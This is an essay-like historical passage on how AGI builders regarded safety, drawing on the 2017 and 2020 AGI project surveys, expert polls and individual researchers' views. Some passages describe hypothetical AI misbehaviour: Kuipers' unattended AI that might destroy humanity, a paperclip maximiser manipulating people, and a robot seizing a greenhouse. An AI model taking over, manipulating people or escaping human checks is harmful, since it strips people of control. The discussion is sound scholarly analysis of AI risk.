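*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every active AGI project and record how each dealt with safety. Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, found 45 projects. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72.

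They searched the web and the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings. They also searched two sites that Baum had not searched in 2017, Crunchbase, which lists companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if it had published any update, even a blog post, since the start of 2018. They left out deep learning projects that did not explicitly aim at AGI, because there were too many to study one by one.

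They then gave each project one of four labels, based on what it had made public. The table also shows the 45 projects from the first survey, labelled by the same rules.

| Label | What the project had done in public | First survey | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Made dedicated efforts on AGI safety | 13 | 18 |
| Moderate | Acknowledged the issues without dedicated efforts | 4 | 12 |
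| Dismissive | Argued that the concerns were wrong | 2 | 4 |
| Unspecified | Too little to judge | 26 | 38 |

By this measure, 30 of the 72 projects (42%) showed some engagement with safety. The first survey's figure was 38%, but the two lists are not directly comparable, since 25 of the 39 new projects turned up on Crunchbase or GitHub. When Fitzgerald and colleagues added the projects that the first survey had missed, they counted 70 for 2017, of which 39% were engaged. Builders' public attitudes had therefore barely changed in three years.

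The count of only four openly dismissive projects makes the field look more sympathetic than it was, because a project that did some safety work was classed as active even if it also rejected other people's concerns. Loosemore's company, Susaro, was classed as active because its website promised "an unprecedented degree of safety", although he had called a class of doomsday scenarios logically incoherent.

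Some projects got the label for even less. Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small company, got it for describing its product as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Cyc, a project from the 1980s to teach computers common sense, got it because a partner's website said the software could justify its conclusions. OpenAI, which was doing safety research with DeepMind, had the same label.

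### What silence can hide

The survey classed more than half of the projects as unspecified on safety, but some of their leaders had discussed it at length elsewhere. Fitzgerald and colleagues found nothing on safety from Hutter's AIXI project, though *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) had surveyed research on the subject two years earlier. AIBrain was also unspecified, but its chief scientist was Steve Omohundro, whose paper on the drives of advanced AI had been part of the AGI-08 workshop. Goertzel led both OpenCog, which was classed as active on safety, and SingularityNET, which was unspecified.

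Sceptics led other projects that did not address machine ethics or safety. Paul Rosenbloom, who led the Sigma architecture, questioned in a 2013 interview "whether superhuman general intelligence is even possible". He also considered what might follow if it were possible, and said he had no particular expertise on the matter.

The share of projects engaged with safety would be 94% (68 of 72) if every unspecified project took safety seriously in private, and 42% if none did. Fitzgerald and colleagues considered their data "strongly suggestive of widespread neglect". That reading is reasonable for a company whose elaborate website never mentions safety, but less convincing for a hobbyist who has published little about anything. Thirty of the projects had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, and the largest were over 100 times the size of the smallest. Since OpenAI and DeepMind were among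 the four largest, counting researchers instead of projects could give a very different share.

The finding that academic projects were less engaged than corporate ones also depends on how one project is classified. In 2020, 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects were active or moderate (45%), compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). Moving AIXI from the unspecified group to the active or moderate group would raise the academic figure to 46%. The contrast is clearer when projects are grouped by their stated goals. Of the 20 that aimed only to benefit humanity, 11 were engaged, compared with 4 of the 11 that aimed only to advance knowledge.

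The makers of three long-running university architectures, Soar, ACT-R and CLARION, were all in the unspecified group. The ACT-R website presented the project as a theory of human cognition, and CLARION's stated aim was to investigate "the fundamental structures of the human mind". People who saw themselves as cognitive scientists may not have thought that advice about superhuman machines was meant for them. The three projects' military connections do not explain the makers' silence very well, because the US Navy was also paying for research on moral robots.

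### What AGI researchers feared in 2009

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, questioned 21 attendees of the AGI-09 conference. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and 17 of the 21 were actively doing AI research. The organisers limited attendance to 150, so the sample was at least 14% of those present.

The participants imagined that the first AGI able to pass for human in conversation came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. For each case, they estimated the probability of a strongly negative outcome for humanity. Four put it above 60% in all three cases. Only four gave the same estimate in every case, so most thought the danger depended partly on who built the AGI. Some worried more about the AGI itself, and others about the people who would control it.

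Four out of 21 is 19%, but even if the sample had been random, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 8% to 40%. The sample was not random, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* says that people at such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon human-level AI will arrive. This bias affects their predicted dates more directly than their fears about AI, since someone can expect AGI soon and also expect it to be dangerous.

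The result still matters for the argument about the Scary Idea, because it shows that at least a few people at the conference of Goertzel's own field thought a very bad outcome more likely than not. Goertzel published it in February 2010, eight months before he wrote that he had found no good argument that AGI was highly likely to destroy humanity. These people had not necessarily accepted the institute's reasoning, however. A researcher who mainly feared the military would have wanted rules about who may build AGI and what they may do with it, more than a better goal system.

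### Papers on safety and a conference of their own

The AGI proceedings also indicate what builders discussed. By a simple count, nine of the 50 papers and position statements from 2008 (18%) dealt with social or ethical implications. These were eight of the nine papers from the workshop on that subject, excluding one that introduced OpenCog, and Arkin's paper on military robots from the main programme. The count is based on where each paper appeared and its subject, so it would miss a few sentences on safety in a technical paper.

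From 2011 to 2016, the proceedings included at least five papers mainly about safety:

| Year | Subject | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Agents that delude themselves | Ring and Orseau |
| 2012 | Learning human values | Hibbard |
| 2015 | Raising a baby AGI | Bieger, Thórisson and Wang |
| 2016 | Testing systems that improve themselves | Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber |
| 2016 | Avoiding wireheading | Everitt and Hutter |

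This count is a minimum, not a share of all the papers, but it includes work by Thórisson, Wang and Hutter, who had designed well-known systems or theoretical agents, and by Ring and Orseau, who analysed variants of Hutter's. Safety was evidently a respectable subject at these conferences when a paper presented it as a question about how an agent learns or chooses its actions.

In 2012 the organisers held separate conferences on developing general AI and on its wider implications. The call for papers for AGI-12, which the Amsterdam logic institute ILLC circulated, required each paper to "contribute specifically to the development of Artificial General Intelligence". AGI-Impacts, the conference on implications, took place at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December, according to Vincent Müller's editorial on the event, *Risks of general artificial intelligence*. Müller and Bostrom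 were the academic organisers, and the papers went into a special volume of a different journal.

Counting only the AGI proceedings therefore understates the interest in safety that year. Holding separate events could also have allowed builders to leave safety to others, but the organisers gave AGI-12 participants free admission to AGI-Impacts, which made it easy to attend both. The Singularity Institute also offered a prize, according to the LessWrong post *AGI impacts conference in Oxford in December*.

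Müller and Bostrom also polled people from the two conferences about the future of AI. But their report, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the participants as one group, which makes it hard to separate the builders' opinions from those of people who had come to discuss the risks.

### A machine that understands something

J. Storrs Hall, who wrote for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, thought that Friendly AI was the wrong project to start with. By November 2009 he had suggested that trade would protect people from more capable robots, an idea the blogger Michael Anissimov called "wildly naive".

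Hall relied on the economic law of comparative advantage. If a robot can write 100 reports or pick 100 crates of tomatoes in an hour, and a person can write one report or pick ten crates, the robot gives up one report for each crate it picks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. Both gain if the person picks tomatoes and trades them to the robot for, say, half a report per crate. The person then earns the equivalent of five reports an hour, but could never earn more than ten, because the robot would do better to pick its own tomatoes if it had to give more than one report per crate. A commenter, Tim Tyler, objected that wages might fall too low to pay for food and rent. The law also assumes that the robot would trade for the tomatoes rather than seize the greenhouse where they grow.

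Hall did not defend the suggestion at length. In the Foresight Institute's *Do we need Friendly AI?* (2009), he argued that the "friendliness problem" was a dangerous misreading of the real difficulties. He expected many small problems and remedies. He thought supporters of Friendly AI were trying to redo moral philosophy from scratch and get it right this time. He considered the attempt worthwhile but very unlikely to settle anything.

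Yudkowsky often warned of a machine that turns everything into paperclips because somebody gave it that goal. Hall replied that people had already built a vote-maximising machine, government, and wrongly assumed that it would promote the general welfare. He called this incompetent design and proposed two principles for doing better. Designers should build machines that understand what people want, and machines that know their own limitations and act only where they understand the effects. Before designers could do either, they had to build a machine that understood anything at all in the full human sense.

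Hall agreed with Yudkowsky more than he made it sound. He accepted that a paperclip maximiser would understand people well enough to manipulate them but would lack the right motivations, so understanding alone was not enough. His second principle is more useful to an engineer. In the greenhouse, a team could let the robot treat a plant only if its predictions for that species had been right at least 95% of the time, and could test whether it asked for help with an unfamiliar orchid. The team could start on this long before its robot understood anything in Hall's full sense, even though Hall put understanding first.

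### A weekend with the computers on

Benjamin Kuipers, an AI and robotics researcher, was much less sure of himself. In *What about the Singularity?* (2006), he admitted that on some days the technologies he worked with "scare the daylights" out of him. He imagined that his laboratory builds a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and everyone goes off to celebrate, leaving the computers on. They return 72 hours later. If the AI thinks a million times faster than a person, it has had 72 million hours, or more than 8,200 years, to decide what to do next.

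Kuipers thought the AI would most likely have gone insane from boredom, which was why he did not worry very much. But if it had found ways to educate itself and created similar minds for company, he thought nobody could say what it might do. It might leave, or destroy humanity on purpose or by accident. He hoped that people in 2050 would laugh at this worry as they laugh at the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but he ended with "But perhaps not."

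Boredom is poor protection because it is part of human motivation, and an AI might not have it. A much better safeguard in the story is to turn the computers off before the party. A laboratory could adopt a rule that no experimental system runs unattended, and check the logs for compliance. Kuipers did not propose such a rule. The rule would give the researchers a chance to notice what they had built before it had thousands of years alone, though it would not make the AI friendly.

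Builders could acknowledge the danger of AI without committing themselves to changing anything. Peter Voss, whose company AGi3 intended to develop and sell AGI, mentioned "risks and dangers" in a 2015 interview, and Fitzgerald and colleagues labelled the company moderate for that reason. In the same interview he predicted that AGI would solve many of humanity's problems. Ilya Shishkin, whose small Russian project was also labelled moderate, thought AI was "certainly unsafe" and that the only hope was for it to take pity on people.

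### Kruel's question about extinction

Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts, starting in 2011 and probably finishing in 2012. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, he asked each for the probability that "badly done" AI would cause human extinction, and he defined "badly done" AI as AGI that could modify itself and was not provably safe. He was in effect asking whether they believed the Scary Idea. Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, so any self-modifying AGI he built would have been badly done by Kruel's definition.

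Most found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes, a pioneer of logical AI, answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Brandon Rohrer, who was building a general learning program for robots, put the probability below 1%. Wang did not think it made sense to speak of a probability. Hall considered extinction unlikely but conceivable, most probably through a doomsday device that some military had built. By contrast, Michael Dyer thought people were certain to lose their dominance and would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

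AI Impacts selected these short answers arbitrarily, and many of the experts were not building AGI. Of the 27 interviewees whose forecasts were detailed enough to use, AI Impacts classed 10 as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers. Legg, who was certainly a builder, had taken the danger much more seriously in 2011. Rohrer's answer also helps to interpret the later survey, where his project was one of the 38 with no public position on safety.

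The following table sorts these reactions, and two more from the 2020 survey, by the reason behind them.

| Person or project | Reaction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hayes | The idea is ludicrous | Rejects the premise |
| Rohrer | Extinction is very improbable | Rejects the premise |
| Rosenbloom | Superhuman intelligence may be impossible | Doubts the premise |
| Kuipers | The AI would probably go insane | Doubts the premise |
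| Wang | No meaningful probability exists | Rejects the question |
| Hall | Machines must first understand something | Too early, and the wrong problem |
| Cerenaut, an Australian company | Warnings distract from harm that AI already does | Other priorities |
| Eray Özkural, of the Omega project | The risk is "comical" | Rejects the premise |
| Dyer | People will lose their dominance | Accepts much of the premise |
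| Voss | AGI carries risks | Accepts some of the premise |

Nobody in the table objected that the advice contained nothing a programmer could build, though Hall came close. This is partly because Kruel asked for a probability, and people answering that question tend to talk about whether the danger is real. A builder who thinks the danger is negligible also has no reason to check whether the advice can be implemented. Complaints about implementation came mostly from people who had tried to use the advice, as Goertzel had in 2002.

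A researcher could believe that AGI would never outsmart humanity and still work on machine ethics. Fitzgerald and colleagues list Bringsjord among the writers who dismissed the risk from AGI because they held this belief, but he had spent years on methods for making robots ethical.

### Money, reputation and separate audiences

Some builders thought the argument was partly about money. Fitzgerald and colleagues quote a podcast's description of Özkural's views, which accuses Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others of "capturing valuable research budgets" with fear-mongering. *Timeline of AI safety* records that in 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gave $30 million to OpenAI, a non-profit that was building AGI, and an eighth as much, $3.75 million, to MIRI, the builders' best-known critics. Both grants came years after Hall, Kuipers and the experts Kruel interviewed had given their opinions.

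Rivalry over funds is also hard to reconcile with the 2009 survey, in which most experts did not think that even $100 billion a year would bring AGI much sooner. Several thought it would slow the work because many researchers would concentrate on making money and on administration. Money could also draw builders towards safety. The Singularity Institute had helped to pay for OpenCog, and Fitzgerald and colleagues gave Steunebrink's company, NNAISENSE, a moderate label instead of none because of his proposal to the Future of Life Institute.

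Reputation may have mattered more for builders who said nothing. AGI was a marginal subject, and Fitzgerald and colleagues mention that a series of AI events sponsored by the Obama White House avoided any association with it. A researcher struggling to get "general intelligence" taken seriously had good reason not to bring up extinction as well. This explanation is plausible, but indifference would have produced the same silence, so the surveys cannot confirm it.

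The evidence for separate audiences is better. The ACT-R and CLARION groups described their work as the study of the human mind, and the AGI-12 organisers directed papers on wider implications to another event. Yudkowsky's early writing had circulated on SL4 and the institute's own website, where cognitive scientists were unlikely to see it. Separate audiences cannot explain why Hall and Özkural, who knew the argument, rejected it, but they could explain why many of the 38 projects took no position. Fitzgerald and colleagues recommended interviewing builders as a next step. Asking builders who took no position whether they had ever read a proposal for Friendly AI would distinguish those who had rejected the advice from those who had never seen it.
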